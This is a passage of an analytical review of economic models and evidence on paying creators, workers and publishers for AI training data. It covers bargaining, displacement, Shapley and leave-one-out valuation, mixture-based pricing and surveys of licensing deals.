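Bargaining is quite different for someone who controls a large collection of data. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) models a single seller facing AI firms that have data of their own. The seller doesn't know how good each firm's data is. It might offer cheaper, partial datasets aimed at different kinds of firm, but a firm can buy a dataset meant for another and retune its own model to suit it. Under a common technical condition on the mix of buyers, the seller does best to offer the full dataset at one price.

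In one example, some firms have a safety filter that classifies responses correctly 70% of the time, and the seller's full dataset would raise that to 100%. At the seller's most profitable price, those firms pay the full value of the improvement. Individual contributors in the worked example have far less pricing power because the developer can always use someone else's data instead. A union would have the seller's power only if it controlled nearly all the substitute data.

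*What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) models payments for music used in AI training and treats a major record label with a unique catalogue separately from ordinary musicians. A platform can't credibly make such a label a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the two negotiate. The label gets what it would have earned without a deal, plus a share of the joint gain that depends on its bargaining power. If no one can reliably trace a song's influence on the model, a royalty is risky, and both sides prefer to move towards a fixed fee. So even a seller with strong bargaining power may give up some of the upside that an equity stake would bring.

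*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) points out that most individuals fall below the minimum size at which AI labs will make a deal, so they never get to negotiate. If each person were paid $9, the cost of finding them, agreeing terms and sending the money could use up the whole payment, regardless of who legally owns the data. An organisation that signed one contract for thousands of people would save much of that cost, even if it never threatened to withhold their data.

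Who makes the offer may affect how the two sides divide the gain from a sale more than it affects the total gain. *Selling Data as a Digital Good with Scaling Valuations* considers one buyer with a private valuation and one seller with a private cost. Letting either of them propose the deal secures a constant fraction of the possible gain. The proposer can normally keep more of it, so contributors have a good reason to want to name the terms.

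### What the models assume

All these results depend on an assumed relationship between the amount of data and its value. In most of the models, one person's data can substitute for another's, which is why individuals have so little power. Bergemann and colleagues also describe the opposite case. Suppose people's needs for a medical treatment are unrelated but everyone misjudges the risks in the same way. Data from many people reveals the shared mistake, which helps each of them understand her own need but doesn't help a producer predict the need of someone who refuses to share. The intermediary then can't buy the data cheaply enough to make a profit, even though sharing it would make consumers better off.

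Researchers have begun removing data and retraining models to test whether writers are closer to this case or to the usual one. If developers keep moving to harder tasks, as Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues conjectured, experts' contributions might complement each other more than web users' contributions do.

Most of the models also describe consumer data. For Acemoglu and colleagues, the price a person accepts reflects her loss of privacy, and for Bergemann and colleagues, the higher prices she may face in shops. Neither is the main worry of a journalist whose articles help train a competitor. Jones and Tonetti come closer to the journalist's case, since their standard example of data is input to machine learning. But they assume that data becomes worthless after one period, so people have to keep supplying it and keep getting paid, rather like workers. A book that a developer can reuse for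 years doesn't fit that assumption.

None of these three models includes a price for chips either, though in the worked example the cost of chips and staff determined whether a complete union could win $500 a member or only $150.

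## Economic models of how payment changes jobs, prices and new work

Many data contributors also sell the work that the data records, as photographers sell photographs and employees sell working hours. Once a firm has to pay for the data, it may change how many photographs it sells or how many people it employs, so even a generous payment can leave a contributor with fewer customers or without a job.

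### A platform that sells photographs and AI images

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace much like a stock photo site. Two creators with different styles sell there, and one does better work. Customers have different tastes, and each buys at most one item. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for images from its own AI, which it trains on that work. A creator's photograph doesn't quite match a customer's taste, but an AI trained on both creators' work matches it exactly. Each creator decides whether to stay on the platform, which costs her something, and if she leaves, the platform can't train its AI on her work.

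Luo and colleagues compare two rules. The first requires creators who want to sell on the platform to let it train on their work, and the platform keeps all the AI revenue. The second, inspired by Shutterstock's fund for contributors, lets creators opt out of training and splits a fixed percentage of AI revenue equally among those who contribute. Creators receive the same percentage of sales of their own work under both rules.

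The table applies their formulas to 1,000 customers, using the paper's illustrative values scaled to dollars. A photograph that suits a customer perfectly is worth $70 to him if the stronger creator took it and $40 if the weaker one did. Creators get 30%.

| | Before AI | AI, data unpaid | AI, data paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photograph | $27.50 | $35 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI image | – | $55 | $55 |
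| Weaker creator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI images sold | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | $500 | $0 | $7,100 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | $2,600 | $2,800 | $8,100 |
| Platform's profit | $10,600 | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Customers' gain (value minus price) | $9,800 | $6,200 | $300 |

When the platform pays for data, the weaker creator loses all her customers but is still much better off. This is because of what the platform has to do to keep her when it doesn't pay.

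Suppose the weaker creator leaves. The AI is then trained only on the stronger creator's style, and customers with other tastes have to put more effort into their prompts. That effort makes the AI less attractive to them by exactly as much as the mismatch in taste makes the stronger creator's photographs less attractive. So if the AI is the better buy for one customer, it is the better buy for all, and the stronger creator loses her sales and leaves too. Without either creator's data, the platform's AI is no better than the general tools people already have, and nobody pays for it. If the AI isn't the better buy, it sells nothing. Either way the platform earns less than it did before AI, so it needs the weaker creator to stay.

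When the platform doesn't pay for data, the photographer stays only if her 30% share of sales covers her costs of about $516. The platform would like to charge more for photographs, because higher prices push customers towards AI images, and it keeps all the revenue from those. But it can only raise the price to about $35, where she sells 49 photographs and just covers her costs. If it charged a dollar more, she would leave and take her data with her.

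Payment removes this limit. Her share of AI revenue is about $7,600, so she stays whether or not anyone buys her photographs. The platform can raise their price to $62.50, more than any customer would pay. The AI images are no better or cheaper than before, so the higher price of photographs accounts for the whole loss of sales.

The combined gain to everyone rises by about 5%, since more people get an image that matches their taste. But customers lose nearly all of their previous gain, because the platform charges exactly what an AI image is worth to them.

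The weaker creator also does badly under the unpaid rule, keeping fewer than half her old customers and making no profit. But her sales don't fall further as the AI improves, because the platform raises only the price of AI images. Under the paid rule, the price of photographs rises too. Once AI images are as good as the stronger creator's work, neither creator sells anything, and each earns $10,500 before costs, all from AI revenue.

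In this example the platform does better by not paying, so creators would need a law to get the money. If the creators' costs were high enough, the platform would pay voluntarily, because keeping the weaker creator through sales would mean selling a lot of cheap photographs.

### Where the result breaks down

The displacement depends on customers finding the AI easy to direct. If getting the right image takes a lot of prompting, the platform has to discount AI images, which makes them less profitable. In the example, the weaker creator regains customers once the prompting effort costs each customer about $36, for an image otherwise worth $55.

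Splitting AI revenue by contribution to the AI's quality, instead of equally, would cut her payment from about $7,600 to $5,550 and give the difference to the stronger creator. Prices and sales would stay the same, so the change would not by itself bring her sales back. This result can fail if her photographs also do little to improve the AI, because her share may then no longer cover her costs at those prices. An equal split would keep her on the platform even in that case, because the AI still needs her pictures to cover her style. Luo and colleagues do not work out what the platform would do if her share no longer covered her costs.

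The assumption that a creator takes her data with her matters more in practice. It fits licences that come up for renewal, or a platform that needs a steady flow of new pictures. A platform with permanent rights to old work has less reason to protect creators' sales even before payment is introduced, so payment would cause less extra displacement. The same is probably true of a platform with a million creators, where one departure hardly matters. The mechanism also requires one firm to set both prices. The developer of a general chatbot doesn't set the price of novels, so the model is little help in predicting how a licence fee would affect novelists.

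The 30% is an assumption too. If the platform shared only 2% of AI revenue and sold the same number of images, the weaker creator would get about $510, slightly less than her costs. She would need a share of about 4% to match her income before AI.

### Whether people keep making new work

Luo and colleagues hold the quality of each creator's work fixed and leave open whether creators who live on AI revenue would keep making new pictures. Splitting that revenue equally gives them little reason to make better ones. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (2025) models creators who choose how much to make and how much of it to share with a platform's AI, and the platform can reward them for both.

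Dai and colleagues model how payment affects creators' effort when a single AI firm buys new work. If the firm can take work for free, creators make no effort, because the model assumes they earn nothing from anyone else, such as readers. As a warning sign, they cite the fall in traffic at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, after ChatGPT appeared. But Stack Overflow's users weren't paid for answers before ChatGPT either, so the fall doesn't show that payment would bring them back.

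Strong property rights do better, but in the earlier worked figures for this model the most original creators still supply only half the ideal effort. The market fails in this model even when negotiating costs nothing, although lawyers often blame failed data markets on the cost of negotiating with millions of people.

Over time the shortfall can affect the AI itself. Dai and colleagues assume that the better a model gets, the more conventional creators lean on it, and so the more errors they share. Buying more of their work averages out individual mistakes but not shared ones. If all the original creators leave, the model's precision *K* (roughly, how small its errors are) can't rise above the level at which

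*K* = 1 / (β²(σ² + λ*K*)),

where β measures how closely creators follow the common trend, σ² how much that trend varies, and λ how much a better model adds to their shared error. With β and σ² both set to 1, the ceiling is 1 if AI tools have no effect on creators (λ = 0), and 0.5 if λ is 2. Original work has no such ceiling, since each unit adds as much as the one before.

Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision". The result assumes that the firm offers everyone the same price and cares only about immediate profit. A more patient firm might pay extra to keep original creators. The model also leaves out other ways of catching errors. The ceiling is probably less of a problem in programming, where a computer can run and test the code.

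The intermediary proposed as a remedy pays a fixed sum as well as a price for effort, because a fair hourly price alone would drive the firm away. In the earlier example, each hour the creator works adds $100 to the model's value. At the firm's own price of $50 an hour, the firm gains $1,250 and she gains $625 after counting the cost of her effort. At $100 an hour she works the ideal 50 hours, but the firm pays $5,000 for work worth $5,000 and gains nothing. It loses money if it also has to cover the intermediary's running costs.

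The intermediary keeps the rate at $100 an hour and transfers a fixed sum between the creator and the firm. With equal bargaining power and no running costs, the creator gives back $1,250, perhaps as a deduction from her pay. The firm still gains $1,250, and she now gains $1,250 too. The fixed sum can also go to creators who could earn more elsewhere. They get enough to match those earnings, and this subsidy keeps original people in the market. An AI firm could offer a similar contract itself, but it would set the fixed sum to keep the entire gain.

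Creators might not join such a body voluntarily, and it would probably need an exemption from antitrust law. Setting prices could also get harder, because a picture made mainly for training has no market price to start from, unlike a photograph that people buy for their walls.

### Employees who produce the data that replaces them

An employee's situation is different, because the firm that collects the data also decides whether to keep the job. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026), a set of conference slides, uses wage records to simulate the next two decades.

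The wage evidence comes from a US Census survey of businesses linked to tax records. It covers about 900 firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022 and compares employees within the same firm and year. Wages grew 2–3% faster for people in the occupations most exposed to AI than for their colleagues, and exposed workers were no more likely to lose their jobs. But at firms that cut staff after adopting AI, exposed workers' wage growth two years later was about 6–7% lower than the pattern at other firms would suggest.

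This evidence mostly predates chatbots, and it classifies people by the occupation they had before 2020, so it can't show whether firms have since hired fewer beginners. It also doesn't measure the data workers generate. The gains were larger in occupations where firms do their own AI research. This may be because workers are valuable partly for the data they generate, but there are simpler explanations, such as research firms needing more engineers.

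In the simulation, each worker has some skills that data can replace and some that it can't. While she works, the firm accumulates data about the replaceable skills, and it can also buy data from outside. It can then leave the job alone, use data for the replaceable part and keep her for the rest, or dismiss her and produce with data alone. She can retrain while unemployed.

The crucial assumption is that data and her remaining skills are complements, so that more data makes those skills more productive. Chequer and colleagues infer the strength of this complementarity from the 2–3% wage gap and estimate that it is fairly weak, so firms can still swap one for the other quite easily. With this complementarity, unemployment rises from 4.5% to at most 6.3%, even if the share of skills open to automation grows ninefold. If data instead becomes a perfect substitute for those skills and exposure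 rises as well, unemployment reaches 14.8%.

So the reassuring result depends on a relationship estimated from early adopters, and it could change if AI learns the skills that are now hard to replace.

The simulation also includes an insurance fund, financed by a tax of about 0.7% on firms' profits and data sales, that pays roughly $120,000 to people who lose their jobs to full automation. Only one in ten of them can prove that automation was the cause and collect the money, which helps explain how the tax can fund payments this large. For someone who doesn't yet know what skills she will have, the fund is worth as much as a 0.7% rise in lifetime consumption. A tax of 0.1% gives more than half that benefit.

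### Wages, revenue shares and insurance

Under all three arrangements someone can be paid and still be displaced, but she doesn't always come out ahead.

Higher wages can speed up the replacement of workers by AI. In a simulation by Chequer and colleagues, firms promise workers a share of their output, and the larger that share, the more a firm gains by replacing a worker completely. Some people become "pace setters", who take short, well-paid jobs setting up the AI that then does the work.

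Workers may react before that happens. In an experiment by Cullen and colleagues with 1,039 US employees, those who learned that workplace recordings can train AI were less willing to document their work. Their economic model explains why. If a worker documents her work this year, the firm can fall back on AI next year, so she has to accept a lower wage. If each worker sells her own data, the payment can be smaller than the wages lost. Suppose two call-centre agents' recordings would teach an AI the same things. The firm loses nothing if one of them refuses, so neither can charge for her recordings, yet the AI weakens both agents' position in wage negotiations.

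The weaker photographer does better than the call-centre agents mainly because she receives a percentage of all AI revenue. Her payment doesn't shrink when her pictures resemble someone else's, and it grows as the AI improves. An individually negotiated fee would have neither advantage. But she depends on the platform continuing to need her data and on someone having set a decent percentage.

Insurance pays people for losing a job, so it can reach workers whose data would earn nothing in a data market. It hardly affects the firm's decision to automate, because the tax is so small. It also doesn't give workers a continuing share of AI rents, since they collect the $120,000 only once, however profitable the systems that replaced them become.

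## Experiments that measure what data is worth to a model

Paying contributors in proportion to what they add requires measuring what they add, a step the economic models leave out. Machine learning researchers have tried to measure it, mostly by training models with and without some of the data or by estimating what would happen if they did.

### Two ways to credit three people

Suppose Nora and Hugo, who write crime novels, and Dr Patel, who writes up rare diseases, supply all the data for a small model worth $100. With only Nora's books or only Hugo's, the model would be worth $60. With both, it would be worth only $70, because it learns much the same things from each. Dr Patel's notes add $30 whatever other data the developer uses.

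*Leave-one-out* valuation measures the marginal value of each person's data. The developer removes one person's data, retrains the model and records the drop in the model's value, which is $10 for Nora, $10 for Hugo and $30 for Dr Patel. These drops add up to $50, half the model's value, even though removing both novelists' data would reduce its value by $70.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, pays each person the average of what they add over every order in which the contributors could join:

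| Order of joining | Nora adds | Hugo adds | Dr Patel adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, Hugo, Patel | $60 | $10 | $30 |
| Nora, Patel, Hugo | $60 | $10 | $30 |
| Hugo, Nora, Patel | $10 | $60 | $30 |
| Hugo, Patel, Nora | $10 | $60 | $30 |
| Patel, Nora, Hugo | $60 | $10 | $30 |
| Patel, Hugo, Nora | $10 | $60 | $30 |
| **Average** | **$35** | **$35** | **$30** |

These payments add up to the full $100. Dr Patel earns three times as much as a novelist under leave-one-out but slightly less than one under Shapley. Leave-one-out measures what the developer would lose if one person withdrew their data today, while Shapley splits the credit for overlapping data between the two people who supplied it. In the earlier example of a million equal contributors to a $1 billion model, Shapley would give each of them $1,000, compared with $100 if each were paid their marginal value.

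### Why researchers rely on estimates

Vincent and Hecht (2023), in *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, count the training runs needed to calculate exactly what each contributor's data is worth to a model. The leave-one-out method needs one run for each contributor. The Shapley method needs one for every possible group of contributors, including the empty group, so three people require eight runs and thirty require more than a billion. Training a large model once can cost tens of millions of dollars.

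One shortcut is to draw a few random orders instead of going through them all, though this still means a lot of retraining. Another is to use a formula. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, prove that with many contributors, a person's Shapley value comes close to

(her amount of data ÷ the average amount) × (how usefully her data differs from everyone else's) × (log *I*) / *I*,

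where *I* is the number of contributors. With a million contributors, this is about 14 times her leave-one-out value. The proof assumes that a model's quality depends on the mix of data and not on the amount, so someone whose data looks like everyone else's gets next to nothing. That assumption fits a classifier better than a language model, whose developers keep gaining from more text.

*Influence functions* avoid retraining. Each training example pushes the model's parameters, the numbers it learns, in some direction. The method compares that push with the direction that would reduce the model's errors on a set of test questions, after correcting for how sharply errors change around the current parameters. An example gets a positive score if its push would reduce those errors. Vincent and Hecht describe how researchers at Anthropic applied this method to language models and found that a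 few passages accounted for much of the total influence. But in the cases the researchers examined, the model had learned from many passages together, and what it learned could not be attributed to only a handful of them.

In 2024 Jiachen Wang and colleagues showed how to calculate Shapley values within one training run. Training consists of many small steps, each on a small batch of examples. The arithmetic within a step is simple enough to credit each example without retraining, and the method adds up these credits over the whole run. The resulting values apply to a single model, trained on its data in a particular order. This may be what matters for paying people, since the firm sells that model.

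### How accurate the estimates are

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, compared three methods on the same data. For each source they measured the loss from removing it (leave-one-out), averaged its influence scores over at most five documents, and estimated its Shapley value from 64 random orders. In several subject areas, the influence scores tended to rank the sources in the opposite order to their measured usefulness. They think this may be because they used so little training data. Leave-one-out did well, but they calculated both its scores and the measure of usefulness with the same small model, so the agreement is weak evidence about any other model.

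That model was a logistic regression, a simple classifier very unlike a chatbot. To estimate values for a large model, Xu and colleagues multiply each measured value by (small size ÷ large size)^0.28, using an exponent they describe as a default. If the large model is a million times bigger, every value falls to about 2% of what they measured. An exponent of 0.2 would give 6% and an exponent of 0.4 would give 0.4%, so a modest change in the exponent would change the price by a factor of 16.

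A better test checks predictions against models trained afterwards. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh and two co-authors (2026) estimated how much different kinds of text raise each other's value. They used the estimates to predict a best and a worst mixture, trained models on both, and found that the models ranked as predicted. This is fairly good evidence that developers can value broad categories of text, but the method can't separate the value of one author's text from another's within a category.

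The case for valuing individual works is much weaker. Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, puts one work's marginal contribution to a collection of a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) at approximately zero. Sag also argues that nobody can reliably trace which works influenced a model's output. An estimate of a value so close to zero could easily be off by more than the value itself.

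### Whether contribution scores work as prices

Sellers can also game the scores. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) simulates a market with one buyer and three sellers. Each seller reports her cost of sharing data, in effort or lost privacy, and the buyer takes less from sellers who report high costs. One seller, whose true cost is 5, earns most by reporting 9 if the buyer pays by leave-one-out, and by reporting 8 if the buyer pays by Shapley value.

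Leave-one-out pays a data seller the difference in value between the model trained with her data and the model trained without it. If she exaggerates her cost, the buyer takes less of her data and more of other people's, so the model stays nearly as good. Her payment falls only a little even though she supplies much less data, and the other sellers bear the cost of supplying more. Under the Shapley rule, the exaggeration that benefits her most leaves the market as a whole about 8% worse off.

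Fan and colleagues show that older rules from auction theory remove sellers' reason to lie. One rule pays a seller what her data adds to the model plus whatever her data saves the market on other people's data. This still requires retraining the model without each seller's data. The buyer must also be honest about how much the data helps, which AI developers normally keep secret. If both sides have private information, Fan and colleagues prove that no payment rule can get everyone to tell the truth, leave nobody worse off for taking part, run without a subsidy and produce the best outcome.

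These results apply mainly to new data, because a developer that already has a novelist's book doesn't need to ask what sharing it would cost her.

*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) considers a platform with a fixed budget that announces a payment rule and lets each contributor decide whether to join. If the platform divides the budget by Shapley value, there may be no stable outcome, because somebody always wants to join or leave in response to the others' choices. A simpler rule, which pays each person the budget times her leave-one-out share of the total value, always has a stable outcome. If nobody's costs are large compared with the budget, that outcome also gives the platform at least about half the value it could get if it knew everyone's costs.

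But the simpler rule can leave much of the budget unpaid. With a budget of $50 for the three contributors above, the platform would pay them $5, $5 and $15 and keep $25. With a million contributors and an exponent of 0.1, it would keep 90% of the budget. A platform might like this rule because it gets to keep that money, and people who want to spread AI rents would dislike it for the same reason.

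Pricing data by contribution still has some merit. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* finds that good sellers leave a market that underpays them, and a pricing rule that allows some cheating can still be better than paying everyone almost nothing.

### Who would gain from merit pay

Vincent and Hecht simulated how a *data dividend*, a payment to people whose data has already trained a model, would be distributed under different definitions of data value. They used Beta Shapley, a variant of the Shapley value that lets the designer choose how much weight to give to joining early or late. In the example of Nora, Hugo and Dr Patel, this choice changes the payments even though the books, the notes and the model stay the same. If joining last gets nearly all the weight, a novelist's score falls towards $10 and Dr Patel earns three times as much as the novelist.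 If joining first gets nearly all the weight, the novelist's score rises towards $60 and Dr Patel earns half as much.

In their simulations, seemingly minor design choices greatly changed how the money was distributed, and some produced extremely unequal payments. They warn that a badly designed dividend could turn into a handout to people who are already well off. Valuations can also be noisy, which could make payments seem arbitrary.

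Payments became more equal and depended less on the designer's choices when people pooled their data into groups. Valuing a thousand groups also takes far fewer training runs than valuing a million people. But each group has to decide how to divide its money among its members. If it shares equally, which is probably the easiest thing to agree on, pay mostly stops reflecting the value of each member's data, and members lose some of their incentive to supply better data.

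These simulations used small classification tasks, so the degree of inequality could well differ for a chatbot. The finding that the definition of value affects who gets the money depends less on the task, because it follows from the arithmetic.

### Prices from the training recipe

Weyl and Castro Fernandez, in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, propose to avoid valuing individual items. Developers already choose a *data mixture*, the proportions in which they blend news, code, social media comments and so on. They also estimate *scaling laws*, curves that predict how performance improves with more data and computing power. Weyl and Castro Fernandez would use the mixture to divide the payment among sources and the scaling laws, with some economic theory, to decide how large it should be. Put as a formula, the idea is

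payment to a source = value of the model × data's share × the source's weight in the mixture.

Suppose a model is worth $1 billion, data's share is 10%, and news makes up 5% of the training mixture. News sources would then share $5 million. This calculation doesn't require retraining the model, which answers the objection that measuring the data's value costs more than the data is worth. The publishers would still have to divide the money, perhaps by word count.

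A source's mixture weight mostly reflects what a little more of that source would add. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) describes the gain from each source as *a* + *b* log *c*, where *c* is the computing power used on it, *a* is a fixed contribution and *b* sets how fast the gain grows. A developer gets the most from a limited amount of computing power by dividing it among sources in proportion to *b*, so *a* has no effect on the split.

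Suppose medical papers have *a* = 10 and *b* = 2, while forum posts have *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. With 100 units of computing power, each source gets 50 units and therefore the same weight, but the medical papers contribute 17.8 and the forum posts 8.8. This rule assumes that sources don't affect each other, but Hamidieh's results suggest that they do.

Mixture weights could still serve as prices, since ordinary prices also reflect value at the margin, which is why water is cheap. But they are a poor measure of a source's total value. A union of all the medical authors that could credibly withhold everything would be right to ask for more than a price based on its weight.

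RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay from an advocacy group that Weyl founded, predicts that the method would direct money to data that measurably improves a model, rather than to tiny universal payments or windfalls for large publishers. Small specialist collections could do well, because developers can reuse a scarce source 15 to 20 times when they mix it with general text, according to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, a paper from Apple. At 15 repetitions, a collection making up 0.5% of the available text could supply about 7% of what the model reads, although the model learns less from each repetition.

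The mixture weights also depend on what the developer wants. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) defines the best mixture as the one that minimises a weighted sum of errors on different kinds of text, and the developer chooses how much each error counts. A firm that decided to concentrate on coding would cut the novelists' share even if the novels stayed the same. Pay usually follows demand, but here the buyer would also produce the figures that determine the price. If developers had to pay for text according to its weight in the mixture, they would have reason to shift towards text they can use for free.

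Other findings suggest that the weights are less precise than they look. *AutoScale* (2024) found that the best mixture changes with the amount of training data, so small trial runs can give the wrong proportions for a large one. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, concludes that scaling laws still give little precise guidance on how to divide a training budget among kinds of text.

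### How large data's share would be

Scaling laws are harder to use for deciding the total. The Google DeepMind estimate that Kasy describes has separate exponents for a model's size and for the amount of text it is trained on. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to size multiplied by text. If a developer has divided its computing power between the two as well as possible, a 1% larger model and 1% more text each cut the avoidable error by the same amount, about 0.15%. Text therefore seems to deserve half the credit.

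But training a model of the same size on more text takes more chips. With the same chips, a developer that uses 1% more text has to train a 1% smaller model. The two effects cancel out, so the extra text is worth nothing. Data's share is therefore half or zero, depending on whether the developer also buys more chips. Only a developer that is short of text would gain from more of it without buying chips.

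Errors also have to be converted into dollars, and a model that predicts text 1% better doesn't necessarily earn 1% more. Jones and Tonetti's guess of 0.03 to 0.10 for the exponent on data would give data between 3% and 10% of the value. For a model worth $1 billion, that is $30 million to $100 million, and the range is so wide that the parties would probably have to bargain over the total anyway. Collective schemes, such as the one in Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), also avoid item-by-item licensing, and they don't need a scaling law.

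### What it would cost to write the data again

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate what it would cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assume that people type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about $2 per thousand words.

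Even so, the data would cost roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models, and about 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. The wage estimate is surely too low for good writing. By that estimate, the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, whereas the publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing.

This is good evidence that models depend on an enormous amount of unpaid effort. But *replacement cost*, the cost of making something again, is different from value. Copying out a telephone directory by hand would cost thousands of dollars, and nobody would pay for the result. Kandpal and Raffel's method assigns the same cost to a page of spam as to a page of a physics textbook. It also charges the full cost of each text to a single model, although the author wrote the text for readers, and other developers can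 train on it too.

If developers had to pay these wages, they would use much less text, choose it more carefully and reuse it more often. Replacement cost therefore doesn't measure what contributors would earn in a market.

One commercial price is far lower. According to the investor Tom Tunguz, Meta charges business customers more if they don't let it keep their data, and the difference works out at $1.24 per million tokens. At Kandpal and Raffel's wages, writing a million tokens would cost about $1,600. For 15 trillion tokens, the amount Sag gives for Meta's Llama 3 model, the totals are about $19 million at Meta's price difference and $24 billion at those wages. Most of this gap probably comes from comparing a discount for sharing data with the cost of writing text. Customers' documents are not books, and a price list may have other purposes, such as winning business, but these hardly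 explain a difference of more than a thousandfold.

### Taking data away

The value of a whole group's data is easier to test, because researchers can remove it all at once. In 2019 Vincent, Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated *data strikes*, in which users of a film recommendation system withhold their data. They concluded that strikes could be effective, particularly alongside a boycott, because the firm then loses customers and also serves the remaining ones worse.

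In a later simulation by Vincent and Hecht, users gave their data to a small competitor of the firm they were protesting against. In some cases, data from 20% of users took the competitor 80% of the way to the best performance the larger firm could reach. This makes it easier to start a rival, but it also means that a firm's model can still perform quite well after the firm loses most of its users' data. The million-contributor example is similar, with a fifth of the contributors producing 85% of the value.

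A more drastic removal test for language models is to train only on text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. In 2025 Kandpal, Raffel and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models this way. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, whose training used similar computing power but included unlicensed text.

That weakens the bargaining position of authors who withhold their work, at least for small models at the 2023 level. Sag argues that developers couldn't train cutting-edge models on public domain and licensed text alone, and results from two small models can't refute that. Removing all unlicensed text measures the combined value of millions of authors' work, so even a large drop in performance wouldn't show how to divide payment among them.

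### Replacing human data with machine-made data

Developers can also replace missing human data with model-generated text. Tunguz's figures imply that Meta's full price is about $1.35 per million tokens. Even at several times that price, generated text is hundreds of times cheaper than paying somebody $3.85 an hour to type. Where the two are equally useful, human writers can't charge more than the price of generated text.

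Human-written and AI-written text aren't always equally useful for training. Models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models can deteriorate, which researchers call *model collapse*. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) models a market in which human data becomes more valuable as AI-written text spreads. The paper assumes this rise in value, describing it as an empirical regularity, so its model isn't evidence for it. If the assumption is right, it mostly helps contributors who can prove that a person wrote their text, which would be hard for a blogger whose posts look like everyone else's.

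Models can also learn by trial and error on tasks whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, learned much of its mathematical reasoning this way, with far fewer worked examples from people than developers had relied on before. But it started from a model trained on human text, and people had written many of the problems. Automatic checking reduces the need for human graders much more for proofs and programs than for eulogies and diagnoses.

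Tunguz argues that the best models now improve mainly through practice after initial training, records of how people use them, and feedback from other AI models. Tunguz also cites estimates that training data and human labelling bring in about $10 billion a year, so cheaper machine-made data has not ended the demand for human work. But this money goes to people who supply something new rather than to those who wrote the text developers already have.

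## Records of licensing deals and court settlements

Developers pay for some existing text and pictures, usually by licensing a whole collection from the company that holds it. Buyers and sellers keep most terms secret, so the public record is incomplete, but it gives a fair idea of who receives the money.

### Two surveys of deals

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 deals from 2016 to 2025, compiled from public announcements, press reports and filings. News is the most common type of data sold, and OpenAI is the buyer in 24 of the deals. Only six mention sharing revenue with contributors, and 57 disclose no price. The disclosed prices total $677.3 million, and the authors say creators' documented royalties round to zero by comparison.

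The $677.3 million total covers 15 deals and combines amounts for different periods, so it is neither a yearly income nor the full value of the contracts. It includes $250 million over five years for News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, and one year's payment of $60 million from Google to the discussion site Reddit. It also includes $72.8 million for the health data company Tempus, but the source cited is the company's results for one quarter, so this may be general revenue rather than a single deal.

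The claim that royalties round to zero results partly from how they were counted. Only one of the six revenue-sharing deals has a published figure, the $2,500 per book that the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors. Jia and colleagues compare this price for one book with the $677.3 million as if it were the total. If 1,000 authors had accepted, they would have received $2.5 million, about 0.4% of the $677.3 million, which is very little but not zero.

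The count of six deals that pay contributors is also rough. In two of them, AI search companies share revenue with news publishers, who needn't pass any of it to reporters. The count also leaves out all eight deals by Shutterstock, the stock photo company, although it has a fund for contributors. Four of the 73 entries, such as the New York Times's case against OpenAI, are lawsuits rather than sales. With these corrections, and assuming Shutterstock's fund covers all eight deals, 12 of 69 deals pay contributors something, or 17% instead of 8%.

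The other survey, *The Economics of AI Training Data*, by Hamidah Oderinwale and Anna Kazlauskas of Open Data Labs, describes 24 larger deals from 2020 to 2025, again from announcements, filings and press reports. They write that seven of the deals pay the original creator and the other 17 reward only intermediaries. However, their table has eight deals that pay creators (one is the Anthropic settlement), nine that don't, and seven with entries such as "unclear", "partial" or "N/A". They give no total, which is sensible because the list includes Meta's purchase of 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI for $14.3 billion. The list also puts Tempus at $200 million over three years, which is very different from the figure in the first survey. Kazlauskas runs Vana, a startup through which people pool their data for sale, so she has a commercial interest in the finding that creators go unpaid.

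Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their list undercounts deals and leans towards large, English-language and American ones. It's hard to say which way secrecy biases the results. A company that pays its contributors well has a reason to advertise it, so the secret deals may be less generous. But the press also won't report on a photographer who sells a few thousand pictures directly to a developer and keeps the whole fee.

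### What the sellers control

A price list that Quartz published in May 2026 and the surveys give the terms of some better-documented deals:

| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Contributors' share |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp to OpenAI | Over $250m for five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | None directly |
| Reddit to Google | About $60m a year | None |
| New York Times to Amazon | $20–25m a year | None directly |
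| HarperCollins to Microsoft | $5,000 a book | Half |
| Shutterstock to several large developers | $25–50m a deal | Part, through a fund |
| Freepik to unnamed developers | 2–4 cents an image, about $6m in all | None directly |
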